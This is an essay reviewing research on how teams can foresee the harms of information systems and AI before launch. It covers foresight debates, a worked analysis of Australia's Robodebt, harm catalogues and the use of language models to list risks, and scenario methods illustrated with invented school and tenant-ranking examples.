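Some information systems researchers ask who did not intend a given consequence, because designers, managers and users often want different things. When a customer service department automates its schedules, managers see less idle time among staff, while employees frequently report rigid hours, less autonomy and a stronger sense of surveillance. The designer may not have intended the surveillance, but a manager may be happy with it. A list of unintended effects written only by the design team will therefore reflect only that team's intentions.

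An effect is unintended in relation to a particular action, so analysing it means tracing it back to that action. Some healthcare organisations introduced privacy safeguards to protect confidentiality, and these disrupted their staff's work. The review attributes the disruption to poor system design. A manager who followed the chain of causes would therefore redesign the system instead of blaming privacy protection itself and possibly weakening it.

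Asking "for whom" separates the people who gain from those who lose. Electronic prescriptions gave some pharmacists more responsibility and influence, but can also increase stress and workload for employees who struggle with the new routine. An average across all staff could hide both effects.

Several of the other questions concern time, such as which consequences appear immediately and which appear only after long use. These are worth asking because, according to the editorial on the dark side of AI, studies of bias tend to examine a single decision, such as one round of recruitment, although the same bias does far more damage early in a career than late. Suppose that an unfair promotion system costs someone 5 per cent of a constant salary. If this happens two years before the end of a 30-year career, they lose a tenth of a year's pay, but if it happens after the second year, they lose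 1.4 years' pay, even before counting the later promotions that depended on the first.

Two of the first three guiding questions do not work before launch because they are about an "observed outcome", which a builder does not yet have. The central questions are easier to adapt, because a team can ask who would not want a certain effect, what would cause it and whom it would hurt. But somebody has to think of the effect first, so the questions are better for examining a suspected harm than for finding a new one. Benbya and colleagues offer them as a shared vocabulary and a starting point, not a prescriptive framework.

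Their practical suggestions are more specific. They recommend consulting people whom a system affects indirectly and keeping an "ethics or risk backlog", a list of concerns that the team reviews alongside its ordinary development work. They also want organisations to build a repository of past problems, which could help with the shortage of comparable cases if organisations were willing to share their failures.

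### Foresight and the dispute over prediction

Other scholars in the discipline think better records of the past will not be enough. They want to study possible futures directly, and have argued for more than 15 years about how to do it.

Chiasson and Davidson (2009), in *Reflections on Being Relevant to Future IS Practice*, looked to the work of Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology. Feenberg distinguishes what a technology is from what it could become, which depends partly on social choices. Chiasson, Davidson and colleagues (2018), in *Philosophical foundations for informing the future(S) through IS research*, developed the idea with examples from research on big data. They wanted to connect the field's knowledge of the past and present to inquiry about the future, which was not yet well established in the field. On this view, a study of how hospitals use patient data today can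 reveal what might happen under other designs or rules, without implying that it will.

In a passage that Barata and colleagues quote, Chiasson and colleagues redefine a successful forecast as one that helps to narrow the gap between the future people want and the one they are likely to get, whether or not the forecast comes true. This definition sensibly allows for self-defeating predictions, but it also lets forecasters take credit whenever a harm fails to appear, even if they were wrong from the start.

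Hovorka and Peter sorted the available methods into four groups. In the first, researchers try to discover the future by extending present data or collecting expert opinion. In the second, called "future-making", they use thought experiments and opposing scenarios to ask how things could be different. In the third, they study sociotechnical imaginaries, which are shared visions of what technology and society might become. In the fourth, they use utopian and dystopian fiction to expose the values of the present. According to Hovorka and Peter, information systems researchers mostly use methods from the first group.

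They object to this reliance on extrapolation for three reasons. Inventions such as the printing press and the internet did not follow predictably from the knowledge of their time. Forecasts also tend to cover a single company, industry or technology and leave out the society around it. Finally, forecasters seldom specify who would benefit from the future they describe.

Hovorka and Peter use the 2002 film *Minority Report* to show what fiction can add. In the film, police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed, and shops identify customers by scanning their faces or eyes. They argue that the film brought out conflicts between privacy, security and profit long before companies built today's data businesses. They add that people could have foreseen from Facebook's business model that it would tend to amplify popular but untrue material. But the film is a weak test of fiction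 as a method, because they chose it after the world had come to resemble it, and nobody in 2002 could have known which of that decade's many dystopias to take seriously.

Hovorka and Peter went further in a 2021 essay, part of a collection of provocations that Burton-Jones, Butler and colleagues introduced in *Examining Assumptions*. They write about the "unprecedented", by which they mean a gradual rearrangement of technology and society that people fail to notice because they interpret it through familiar categories. They recall that leading experts who tried in 1968 to look 50 years ahead correctly expected small computers, long-distance face-to-face communication and social networks, but that most of these technologies had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated".

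The essay concludes that researchers should speculate, making hypothetical statements for which there is no evidence yet. Hovorka and Peter think researchers have a duty to consider the futures their work may bring about, but that this duty does not require predictions. They cite international agreements on biological and chemical weapons, which set rules for things that did not yet exist, even though their drafters could not know every possible lethal combination.

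The 1968 forecasts are good evidence that machines are easier to foresee than their social effects. Extrapolation can still help, though, because many harms have precedents. In the same collection, Tremblay, Kohli and Forsgren mention an internal Amazon study of an AI system for choosing whom to interview. People inspected the system's results and found that it was biased against women, which required little imagination.

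Tremblay and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach to Hovorka and Peter. They propose "theories in flux", which researchers and companies would derive quickly from large amounts of data, use while they are good enough for a particular decision, and then refine or discard. People could check the theories' predictions within weeks. But Tremblay and colleagues do not expect the findings to hold in other places or at other times. Much of the feedback would also arrive only after deployment, so a firm could become very good at noticing harm early without getting better at preventing it.

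A third approach, responsible design science, is closer to what builders do. Design science is the branch of information systems research in which scholars build and evaluate new systems instead of only explaining existing ones. Herwix's dissertation, *Toward a Responsible Design Science Research Ecosystem for the Digital Age* (2024), combines it with responsible innovation. It uses interviews with members of the discipline to develop a framework for what such researchers assume about the world, what they can know, what they should value and which methods they should use.

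Herwix then tries the approach by studying how digitalisation affects the American food sector's ability to survive a catastrophic loss of electricity. The project develops scenarios, including a cyberattack and an electromagnetic pulse, and runs simulation experiments on them. It identifies a risk of "digital fragility", in which a society comes to depend on digital systems that may suddenly stop. Testing individual products would be unlikely to uncover this risk, since each product could work perfectly until the power failed. However, catastrophes are rare, so it may take decades to find out whether the simulated effects are realistic.

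More recent work has not settled the dispute. Ciriello and colleagues doubt that prediction is the main problem. Much like Parvin and Pollock, they argue that calling harm "unintended" hides its systemic causes and protects the people who benefit. They want researchers to reject simple cost-benefit calculations, put the most vulnerable people first and involve them as co-creators. These priorities are persuasive, but a team that accepts them still has to find out which design would hurt vulnerable people and how badly.

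To set firmer boundaries for the programme, Schlagwein, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *Digital futures*, define digital futures as a research field concerned with diverse, long-term scenarios that digital technologies influence, and distinguish it from the study of digital transformation. By 2026, some scholars in the field were calling for a return to explicit probabilities. They wanted colleagues to separate predictions from projections, possibilities and hype, and to make more use of Bayesian methods, which start with a stated probability and revise it as evidence arrives.

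For example, suppose a team thinks there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of one to four, that a new system will wrongly accuse many people of fraud. A small pilot then produces a result that is four times as likely if the system will do this as if it won't. Multiplying the odds by four makes them even, so the team should now put the chance at 50 per cent. Both numbers may be poor estimates, but stating them commits the team to a judgement that others can dispute before launch and check afterwards.

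### Procedures and appeals

Information systems research has produced procedures that builders can follow, as well as appeals to care about something, with no explanation of how to do so. Some papers contain both.

ORBIT's *Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT* (2018) offers one of the clearest procedures, a grid of questions for research projects in information and communication technology. Its columns cover the process of the research, its product, its purpose and the people involved. Under "anticipate", a team has to consider whether the product will be socially desirable, how sustainable the outcomes are and whether the right stakeholders are taking part. The grid also suggests tools for answering these questions, such as risk assessments and scenarios.

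Barata and colleagues propose adding an optional section called "Implications for Futures" to research papers, in which authors discuss their results under possible, plausible, probable and preferable futures. The section would be separate from the findings so that readers would not mistake imagined scenarios for evidence. Authors would also explain why they chose those scenarios.

| Proposal | What it involves | Procedure or appeal |
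|---|---|---|
| Benbya and colleagues | Asking who did not intend an effect, what caused it and whom it affects; keeping a list of concerns | Procedure, loosely specified |
| ORBIT | Working through a grid of questions about a project | Procedure |
| Barata and colleagues | Adding a separate section on alternative futures to a paper | Procedure, for authors |
| Herwix | Building scenarios and simulating them, within a wider reform of design science | Procedure in the food project, appeal in the wider programme |
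| Hovorka and Peter | Imagining futures that do not simply extend the present | Appeal, with a catalogue of methods |
| Chiasson and colleagues | Treating a technology's future as open to choice | Philosophical basis for an appeal |
| Ciriello and colleagues | Putting vulnerable people first | Appeal |

The procedures leave much to the builder's judgment. For instance, a builder can easily answer ORBIT's question about social desirability with a confident yes. Value-based engineering is more demanding because its users have to turn the harms they foresee into design requirements. Little evidence exists about which methods find the right harms. Hovorka and Peter acknowledged in 2019 that the field still had to investigate how well the methods in their catalogue suited its research.

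These proposals also give people little reason to take part. Even the compulsory impact statements at NeurIPS were uneven, and an optional section like the one Barata and colleagues propose would probably appeal most to authors who already think about societal consequences. Practitioners may be no keener. Barata and colleagues cite interviews in which information systems professionals expressed no substantial ethical concerns about future technologies.

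### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt programme is a useful test of these ideas because its central error was simple. Australia pays unemployment benefit by the fortnight and reduces it according to what the recipient earns in that fortnight, but the tax office holds annual figures. From 2015 the government compared the two sets of records automatically and, when it had no better information, spread a person's annual earnings evenly across the fortnights.

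Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims no benefits. She then loses her job and receives benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, during which she earns nothing. She reports all this correctly and owes nothing. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

In a simplified version of the rules, a recipient can earn A$150 a fortnight without penalty and then loses 50 cents of benefit for every extra dollar. The computer uses an income of A$1,000 for each fortnight the woman was on benefit, so it calculates that she was overpaid A$425 each time (0.5 × (1,000 − 150)). Over 13 fortnights this creates a false debt of A$5,525.

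A man who earns A$1,000 every fortnight throughout the year also has A$26,000 on his tax record, but his average is accurate and the reduction of A$425 is correct. No program can distinguish these two people from their annual earnings alone. Anyone could have worked this out by hand before launch, so the false debts were foreseeable.

"Unintended" applies to little of this case once we ask whose intentions it refers to. The programmers averaged the earnings deliberately, and the government wanted the programme to find debts and save money. At most, officials did not intend the debts to be false or to cause the severe psychological distress that followed.

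Robodebt caused harm by removing the investigation that used to follow a mismatch between tax and benefit records. Staff had previously asked an employer for details, for example. Under Robodebt, the government relied on average income and expected recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. Restoring the investigation, rather than matching records more accurately, would have solved this problem, because somebody would have looked for the fortnightly earnings before sending a demand.

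Asking "for whom" draws attention to people with irregular work, such as casual employees and students with summer jobs. Averaging did little harm to people with steady earnings, so a test on typical full-year workers could have missed the fault that a test on people who had moved in and out of work would have exposed at once. Adaptive structuration and affordance theory might also have led a builder to ask what recipients would do with a demand they could not easily check; some would presumably pay a debt they did not owe.

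Benbya and colleagues, citing a study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, attribute the failure to a lack of ethical foresight in the programme's design. The royal commission on Robodebt found in 2023 that some officials had seen a fundamental problem before the programme began. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way might not be consistent with the law, and policy staff raised the same objection. Yet the proposal that went to ministers in 2015 said the law did not need to change.

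Officials had asked whether the plan was lawful and received a discouraging answer, but the programme went ahead anyway. A better method of prediction could not have prevented this part of the failure. Of the explanations for why builders do not look ahead, incentives and interests apply here, since the government expected large savings.

Prediction might have helped with questions that the legal advice did not answer, such as how many people would receive false debts and how large those debts would be. Officials could have taken a sample of old cases in which they knew the fortnightly earnings, applied the average and counted the errors. The programme's internal critics could then have shown ministers a number, though it might not have changed the decision. Recipients began to complain publicly soon after the national launch in 2016, but the government kept using averaging until late 2019,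 by which time it could tell without a forecast that many of the debts were false.

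## Listing the harms a system might cause

Officials could have measured Robodebt's false debts before launch because some already suspected that income averaging would create them. Most teams don't start with a specific suspicion, so they first need a long list of possible harms. Breadth matters more than accuracy at this stage, because a team can't examine a harm that nobody mentioned, and it can remove unlikely ones later.

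The listed harms have to be specific. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* collects developers' descriptions of the risks of models they shared on the website Hugging Face. Some wrote only that a model "makes mistakes" or "generates confusion". Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran workshops in which teams listed the effects of a companion chatbot. They told participants that "mental health" was too vague to be useful. A sycophantic relationship with the chatbot was specific enough, because a developer could design something to prevent it.

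Besides its own experience, a team can draw on records of past harm, ready-made categories and prompt cards, members of the public, and language models.

### Catalogues of past harm

A team can look up past incidents involving AI systems like its own and ask whether the same thing could happen again. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) names three records of such incidents that researchers commonly cite: the AI Incident Database, a monitor run by the OECD, and a repository called AIAAIC. The AI Incident Database covers events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. In January 2025 it held 869 incidents, which volunteers had compiled from 4,406 media reports. According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), the database also has a category for variants, which are events with much the same causes and harms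 as an earlier incident.

Looking for harms in AI incident databases takes only reading time, but the databases are a poor guide to how often a harm occurs. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit a case when they happen to read about one. The OECD's monitor sorts news with language models and groups articles within a four-day window, so a later article about the same event may count as a new event. Double counting hardly affects a list of harms, but under-reporting, which the same paper describes as systemic, can leave harms off it.

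*BLIP*, a catalogue from the University of Washington, saves its users much of the reading by summarising articles about the undesirable consequences of technology. Its developers collected 42,405 articles on social media, voice assistants and virtual reality from four technology magazines. They trained a classifier on 1,500 headlines that two of the developers had labelled by hand, and used it to discard articles whose titles did not suggest any harm, which left 26,628. They then used the language model GPT-3.5 to select the articles whose text discussed undesirable consequences for society, which left 2,616. The model summarised the main consequence in each of these and assigned it to one of ten aspects of life, such as health, politics or the economy.

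Users can search the summaries, filter them by technology or aspect of life, and open the original articles. The catalogue held about 5,700 summaries after the developers added other fields and papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction. The developers checked 50 summaries and judged 42 accurate. GPT-3.5 agreed with them on which aspect of life a consequence affected in only 38 per cent of 150 test cases, although many consequences fit more than one aspect. These errors matter less in a tool for prompting ideas than in a reference work, where they would be serious.

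To test the catalogue, *BLIP*, its developers asked nine computer science researchers to list undesirable consequences of the technology they worked on. The researchers worked from memory, then searched the web, then used the catalogue, with up to 15 minutes for each stage. On average, they listed 6.11 consequences from memory, 3.88 more by searching and another 7.00 with the catalogue. Their ideas also became more varied. One participant, who had written more than five papers on social media and mental health, listed only health consequences in the first two stages. With the catalogue, this researcher added consequences for privacy, the economy and freedom of speech.

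The result is harder to interpret because participants always used the catalogue last. They had used up their obvious ideas by then, which probably put the catalogue at a disadvantage, but they also spent longer on it, an average of 10.5 minutes compared with 8.2 for the web search. Per minute, they still found about 40 per cent more new consequences with the catalogue than by searching. No comparison group continued without the catalogue, and its developers recruited participants partly through personal connections.

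In a second study, six researchers used the catalogue on their own projects and bookmarked an average of 7.67 relevant articles. One was building a model that took account of users' preferences, and had not thought this feature could have bad consequences until an article suggested that voice assistants might reduce creativity by personalising too much. Three said they would use the catalogue in future projects, and the other three were neutral. Some participants thought that social effects were not their job, much as Do and colleagues had found.

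### Taxonomies and prompt cards

A taxonomy of harms is a set of categories that a team can go through one by one, asking whether its system could cause harm of each kind. A widely used taxonomy by researchers at DeepMind has six categories and 21 subcategories. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which gathered 967 risks from 43 earlier frameworks, extends it to seven categories and 24 subcategories. A team can go through the categories in little more than a meeting. Doing so also reveals the kinds of harm for which the team has no ideas, which a collection of past incidents cannot do.

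What a taxonomy leaves out depends on its purpose. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares a large collection of incidents with a well-known list of security weaknesses in language-model applications. More than a third of the incidents (2,394) fell outside the list, including hiring tools that discriminate, facial recognition that misidentifies people and recommendation engines that radicalise them. Leaving these out is reasonable for a security list, but a team that used it to look for harm to society would miss them all.

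A list of harms also depends on whose viewpoint it is written from. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classified failures of language-model applications from the viewpoint of the organisations that deployed them, and found that the main harm to those organisations was damage to their reputation. A customer who acted on a chatbot's false advice would presumably describe the same failure differently.

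People can also fill in headings without thinking. Hugging Face gives developers a template for describing a model, which includes a section on risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* examines 64,116 descriptions with this section, and 96 per cent of the sections were exact duplicates of others. About 85 per cent contained no substantive information about risks, mostly because developers had left the template's standard text in place.

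Prompt cards are meant to make the exercise more engaging. The Tarot Cards of Tech cover 21 aspects of life, which *BLIP* merges into ten. In the card game Judgment Call, players write imaginary reviews of a product, such as a one-star review from a user whose privacy it has violated. The Responsible & Inclusive Cards contain questions about a project's outcomes, the people it affects and how an organisation governs it.

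Cards need a team with time to spare, and they cannot supply knowledge the players lack. Someone who has never claimed benefits may not think to write a review by a casual worker with a false debt. The designers of the Responsible & Inclusive Cards called for tests of structured methods. The workshops that Govers and colleagues ran provide some indirect support for such methods. Teams did clearly better when they followed a structured method, such as imagining what a particular person would see, hear and feel, than when they started with a blank canvas, though only two teams had the blank canvas.

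### Asking members of the public

*Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022) tested whether online workers could notice harms that developers overlook. It used an existing set of answers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each of several hundred algorithmic tools used by American governments, five workers had read a description, rated whether the tool could have negative effects on society, and explained their rating.

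Some answers were perceptive. One tool selected factories for inspection, and workers pointed out that employees could lose their jobs, health insurance and peace of mind if factories were closed unnecessarily. Another tool mapped the risk of fire in a community, and one worker worried that firefighters who relied on it would neglect the areas it did not mark.

Barnett and Diakopoulos trained a classifier to find uninformative explanations, and it removed a third of all the answers. They then used software to group the remaining 2,560 explanations about society into themes. On average, one worker's explanation covered three themes, two workers' explanations covered five, and five workers' covered 8.7. Each extra worker added fewer new themes, so five workers may be enough for most purposes.

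But the 8.7 themes can't be counted as 8.7 harms, because the 21 themes include "positive" and "neutral", as well as subjects such as the environment, which workers mostly mentioned with approval. The paper's discussion states that five workers identify four times as many areas of impact as one, but its own averages imply just under three times as many.

The workers noticed biased data and harmful errors, but rarely considered decisions that nobody can explain, who is accountable, or large changes in how society works. This is partly because they saw only a short description and nobody asked them about accountability. They were also mostly optimistic. In 61 per cent of the ratings, they denied to some degree that there would be negative effects.

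Who is asked about a system's possible harms probably matters more than how many people are asked, though short answers from strangers are easy to collect. Five casual workers who had claimed benefits would likely have told Robodebt's designers more than fifty people chosen at random would have.

### Asking a language model

A language model can list harms in seconds, for almost nothing. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2024) is an early test of how good such lists are. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to separate the descriptions of technologies from the reported harms in 17,590 news articles that mentioned negative effects of AI. Each of four models then wrote one harm for each of 514 descriptions. GPT-4 and a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, worked from instructions alone, while GPT-3 and another version of Mistral-7B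 were first trained further on harms from the other articles.

Allaham and Diakopoulos rated 99 per cent of the harms that GPT-4 generated very plausible, but they covered a narrow range. Economic effects such as job losses made up 25 per cent of its answers, compared with 10 per cent of the harms in the news. Problems with governing AI made up less than 1 per cent, compared with 7 per cent. None of its answers covered the safety of autonomous systems or the difficulty of detecting AI-generated content. The two models with extra training covered every category, but between 9 and 15 per cent of their output did not describe a negative effect.

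These gaps may be less serious than they look. Each model wrote only one harm per technology, and GPT-4 might have covered the missing categories if it had written two or three. The two categories it never mentioned accounted for only about 16 of the 514 harms in the test. The test also used news coverage as the standard of comparison, so models trained on news coverage were bound to resemble it.

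More recent work suggests that results depend heavily on how people use a model. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, had GPT-4o write short stories about harm from 15 kinds of AI application. When they simply asked for stories, only 35 per cent were surprising and 2 per cent were concrete. They then designed a longer procedure in which the model lists the people a system might affect, including some whom developers would probably overlook, and pairs each with several types of harm. It writes a story for each pair and rewrites the stories to make them less predictable. A program then groups similar stories, picks from the smallest groups, and has the model add detail.

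With this procedure, 78 per cent of the stories were rated surprising and all were rated concrete, though most of the ratings came from GPT-4o itself. In one story, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs according to how much people use each lift. Only one employee uses the accessible lift, so the system keeps postponing its repairs until the lift breaks down with him inside. The longer procedure required 46 times as much processing as the simple request, but took less than a minute per story in the tests.

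Nahar and colleagues also tried the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom had no particular commitment to responsible AI. Those who saw the more striking stories spent about ten times as long looking for harms in their own projects as those who saw ordinary ones, and identified five times as many new categories of harm. The stories get people's attention, but the procedure is designed to select severe and unusual harms, so it could easily mislead a team about which harms are likely.

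In the 2026 paper, Govers and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 with teams instead of individuals. In ten workshops, 54 people listed the effects of either the companion chatbot or a system for allocating donor kidneys, with or without help from the model. Teams with the model produced 48 per cent more ideas about the chatbot, including benefits and remedies, but only 20 per cent more risks (96 compared with 80). Outside raters with legal or engineering jobs also judged the chatbot risks from these teams to be more plausible and more severe.

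For the kidney system, the number of risks rose from 42 without the model to 46 with it, and the raters' scores for plausibility and severity did not differ significantly. Only four teams worked on this system, two with the model and two without, so a gap this small could easily reflect who happened to attend.

People suggested more systemic and long-term risks than the model, which mostly listed failures of the technology. Most participants wanted to think of their own ideas first and turn to the model when they got stuck. This seems wise, because one of them noticed that colleagues became "less critical of what the tool said" when time was short. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are now well behind the best models, so a team would probably get a better list today. But these tests don't show whether the newest models would suggest more risks involving institutions and slow change.

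### Ideas are not predictions

All of these studies measure how many ideas people or models produce, how varied the ideas are, or how plausible they seem, but none checks whether the harms occurred. In the test of *BLIP*, a list of twenty realistic harms that never happen could score much better than a list containing only the one harm that does.

In *LITMUS*, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) come closer to checking predicted harms against actual events. They took 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and had a language model rewrite each as a description of a system that had not yet caused harm. They then asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, whether it agreed with a statement that the relevant risk applied to the system. It agreed in 199 cases.

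But the model also tended to report risks where there were none. Tirupathi and colleagues gave it 120 invented cases in which the risk was not supposed to apply, such as unfair discrimination by a system that helps a car change lanes. It wrongly reported a risk in 32 of them, or 27 per cent. When they reworded the statement to deny the risk, the number of false alarms rose to 55. They also checked 75 of the citations the model gave as supporting evidence, and only a third had the title of a real paper.

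Suppose that four of the 24 subcategories in MIT's taxonomy apply to a system. If the model wrongly flags 27 per cent of the other 20, it will add about five false alarms to the four real risks, so more than half of its list will be wrong. That is acceptable if the team has time to examine all nine entries, but not if it treats the list as a forecast.

Even this test only required the model to agree with a harm that somebody had already named, not to think of one. The incidents were also public, so the model may have seen some of them in training. A better test would be to list the possible harms of real systems before launch, then count the harms that occur, both listed and unlisted.

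### Harms that do not make the news

Journalism influences both the lists and the tests. Volunteers build the AI Incident Database mainly from news reports, and *BLIP* started with technology magazines. For their tests, Allaham and Diakopoulos compared models with news coverage, 84 per cent of it from ten countries, and Tirupathi and colleagues used incidents from the database. A harm that journalists ignore can therefore be missing from a list without any of these tests detecting it.

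Journalists usually need an event to write about. AIAAIC defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public and causes disruption or loss. A gradual decline in poorer people's access to credit would not easily qualify, which helps explain why such slow harms appear less often in the news than on researchers' lists.

Searching for published evidence can make a real risk look unlikely. Tirupathi and colleagues built a system that searches for documents for and against each risk. One of its mistakes concerned Zillow, an American property company that closed its home-buying business after inaccurate price predictions. The search found papers about models that predict house prices very accurately, so the system ruled out the risk. It would also tend to rule out harms too new for anyone to have written about.

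The news is still a useful source because it covers deliberate misuse better than developers do. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, fraud, disinformation and other malicious uses make up 22 per cent of recorded harms, 17 per cent of the risks that researchers mention and only 4 per cent of the risks that developers mention.

A team can correct for uneven news coverage by writing its own list of harms before it opens a catalogue of reported incidents, so that famous cases don't limit the discussion. It can then go through a broad taxonomy and, for each heading its list doesn't cover, write down either a harm or a reason there is none.

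Tirupathi and colleagues also suggest using medical-device incident reports and financial companies' regulatory filings, and *BLIP* proposes adding sources in other languages and people's own accounts of harm. I would add complaints to ombudsmen and tribunal decisions, which often involve problems too ordinary for newspapers to report.

### A list for a tenant-ranking tool

A hypothetical tool ranks people who apply to rent a flat, using their credit history, past rent payments and references from former landlords. It shows each landlord a list with the best-scoring applicants at the top. The harms below are illustrations, each listed beside a source that might well suggest it.

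| Source | Possible harm | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Past incidents | The tool confuses an applicant with someone of the same name whom a landlord evicted | The applicant |
| Past incidents | The tool learns from landlords' earlier choices and gives ethnic minorities lower scores | Minority applicants |
| Taxonomy, under privacy | Landlords keep the financial records of everyone they reject, and a thief steals them | Rejected applicants |
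| Taxonomy, under socioeconomic harm | Most landlords in a city buy the same tool, so all of them reject the same people | People with low scores and their children |
| Imaginary one-star review | An applicant cannot find out why she came fortieth or correct a mistake | The applicant |
| A group of tenants | Tenants stop reporting leaks because they fear a bad reference | Tenants and their neighbours |
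| Language model, simple request | People with no credit history, such as recent immigrants, get low scores | New arrivals and young people |
| Language model, pairing people with harms | A woman who broke a lease to escape a violent partner cannot find a flat, so she stays in a refuge that others need | The woman and those waiting for a place |

The sources overlap, and a good language model might produce most of this table by itself. But a team that stopped at past incidents would list only errors and discrimination, which it could look for by testing the tool on sample applications. Such a test would not reveal that all the landlords in a city had started rejecting the same people, because that depends on how many of them buy the tool.

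The leaks would be even harder to notice. If a tenant doesn't report a leak because she wants to protect her reference, the damp spreads to the flat below, while the landlord sees only that his repair bills have fallen.

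## Building scenarios and tracing knock-on effects

The unreported leaks in the tenant-ranking example are part of a short chain of causes and effects, but most entries on a list of harms don't include such a chain. "New arrivals get low scores", for example, leaves out where those people then live and what happens to their families. Writing out the steps helps a team find a place to interrupt the chain and suggests which step people would notice first.

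A story of this kind is called a scenario. It is a short, internally consistent account of how a possible future could develop from present conditions. Planners have written scenarios since the 1950s, at first for military strategy, public policy and business (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, *Scenarios in Computing Research*, 2025). To show how the main methods work, this section uses an invented example, figures included, of a secondary school that plans to give every pupil a chatbot that helps with homework.

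### Predictive, explorative and normative scenarios

In *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues sort scenarios by the question their user wants to answer. The arts and research network FoAM lists the two subtypes of each type in *Scenario methods*.

| Type | Question | Subtypes | Example from the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | What will happen? | Forecasts; what-if scenarios | How many pupils will use the chatbot every week by next summer? What if the exam board bans AI help with coursework? |
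| Explorative | What can happen? | External scenarios, about events the user does not control; strategic scenarios, about the user's own choices | What could happen to homework if teachers become scarce? What if the school makes the chatbot compulsory? |
| Normative | How can we reach a target? | Preserving scenarios, which adjust present arrangements; transforming scenarios, which replace them | How could the school halve the gap in maths marks between richer and poorer pupils within five years? |

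Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two early scenario writers, would not have called a forecast a scenario. Börjeson and colleagues do, because many practitioners use the word that way. Information systems researchers disagree about extrapolation, and would probably also disagree about whether forecasts count as scenarios.

A team looking for unknown harms will mostly need explorative scenarios, because it doesn't yet know what to forecast. Once the team finds a worrying possibility, it can turn it into a predictive question with a date and a number. Normative scenarios are more useful for deciding what to do about the harm. People often write them by backcasting, starting from the future they want and working out the steps that would lead there.

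### Four futures for a school

An explorative exercise starts by setting the boundaries of the system. GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a guide from the British government's science office, warns that a study of the future of the car may miss changes that a study of mobility would catch. Likewise, the school will probably overlook parents if it studies only the chatbot rather than everything pupils do after lessons. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, recommends in its foresight handbook that a team draw the main parts of the system and the connections between them.

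The team also needs a time horizon. GO-Science suggests 10 or 20 years, or more, but RIVM warns that looking even 10 years ahead may be difficult for technology. Five years would suit the school, since a pupil who arrives at 11 and leaves at 16 would have access to the chatbot throughout their time there.

Next, the team lists the driving forces, which are outside developments that could change how the system turns out. RIVM uses a checklist of demographic, economic, sociocultural, technological, environmental and political forces. For the school, these might include teacher retirements, the school budget, parents' attitudes, the price of chatbots, their electricity use, and exam rules.

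The team ranks these forces by importance and uncertainty, then builds its scenarios on two that rank high on both. If each force can go one of two ways, two forces give four scenarios, but five give 32, which is too many to manage. Forces that are important but fairly certain, such as cheaper chatbots, can appear in all four scenarios.

The two chosen forces should also be fairly independent. If a budget cut nearly always leads to fewer teachers, a scenario with a budget cut and plenty of teachers is hardly worth writing. RIVM describes a check called cross-impact analysis, in which experts fill in a grid with the effect of each force on every other.

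Suppose the school chooses staffing and exam rules. The simplest layout is a two-by-two matrix, and *Scenarios* (2024), from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), has a worksheet for it.

| | Exams forbid AI help | Exams allow AI help |
|---|---|---|
| **School keeps its support staff** | Pupils practise with the chatbot, and staff notice those who can't manage without it | Staff teach pupils to check the chatbot's answers, but families who buy better chatbots gain an advantage |
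| **School cuts its support staff** | Pupils depend on the chatbot for years, then sit their exams without it | Marks are good, and nobody notices the pupils who understand very little |

The team would expand each cell into about a page of narrative, then search it for harms. The bottom-left future is the worst for pupils who struggle, and it results from both forces together. With more staff, somebody would notice the dependence earlier, and with different exam rules pupils would lose fewer marks because of it.

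The team also looks for early signs that one of these futures is arriving. The Asian Productivity Organization's training manual *Strategic Foresight Scenario Planning* (2021) follows its chapter on storytelling with one on implications, options and indicators. A good indicator for the bottom-left future would be a growing gap between marks for homework and marks for supervised tests, which the school could calculate every term.

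According to RIVM, choosing the forces that shape the scenarios is very often the hardest step and requires experience. GO-Science allows several weeks for a team to write new scenarios and test a policy against them, although a team that uses existing scenarios can do a rapid test in a day.

### The futures wheel and Future Ripples

A matrix describes the world around a system, and a team can use a futures wheel to trace the effects of the system itself. Jerome C. Glenn developed the method in 1971, according to Lufthansa Innovation Hub's *Futures Wheel*. Participants write a change in the middle of a sheet of paper and its direct consequences in a ring around it. They then add a second ring for the consequences of those consequences, and usually a third. The version in the University of Twente's *Imagine and Ideate* takes 20 minutes.

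The wheel is simple to draw but can be hard to use. Glenn himself warned that without a skilled facilitator it could produce "messy intellectual spaghetti". *Reinventing the Wheel* (Epp, Moesgen and colleagues, 2022) found that people focused on completing each circle instead of looking for connections. The paper adapts the wheel into a half-day workshop called Future Ripples.

Groups of four to six people work best. Before the workshop, each participant looks for at least three trends or weak signals, which are early hints of change that are not yet trends. In the original workshops, one participant's signal was a conversation with a teenage son about not wanting children because of anxiety over the environment. The group discusses what everyone found and agrees on a "What if" question, called the pebble because its consequences spread outwards like ripples in water.

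Participants then write down consequences on their own for about ten minutes, and each presents the best two or three. A consequence goes on the diagram only when everybody agrees on what directly causes it. The group repeats this for each ring, usually three times. They also label each note as social, technological, economic, environmental, political, legal or ethical, to see which categories they have neglected. Epp and colleagues had tried dividing the wheel into a sector for each category, but this made people think about each category in isolation.

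Finally, participants vote for the best and worst consequences, plot them on a graph of likelihood against size of effect, and discuss what to do about them.

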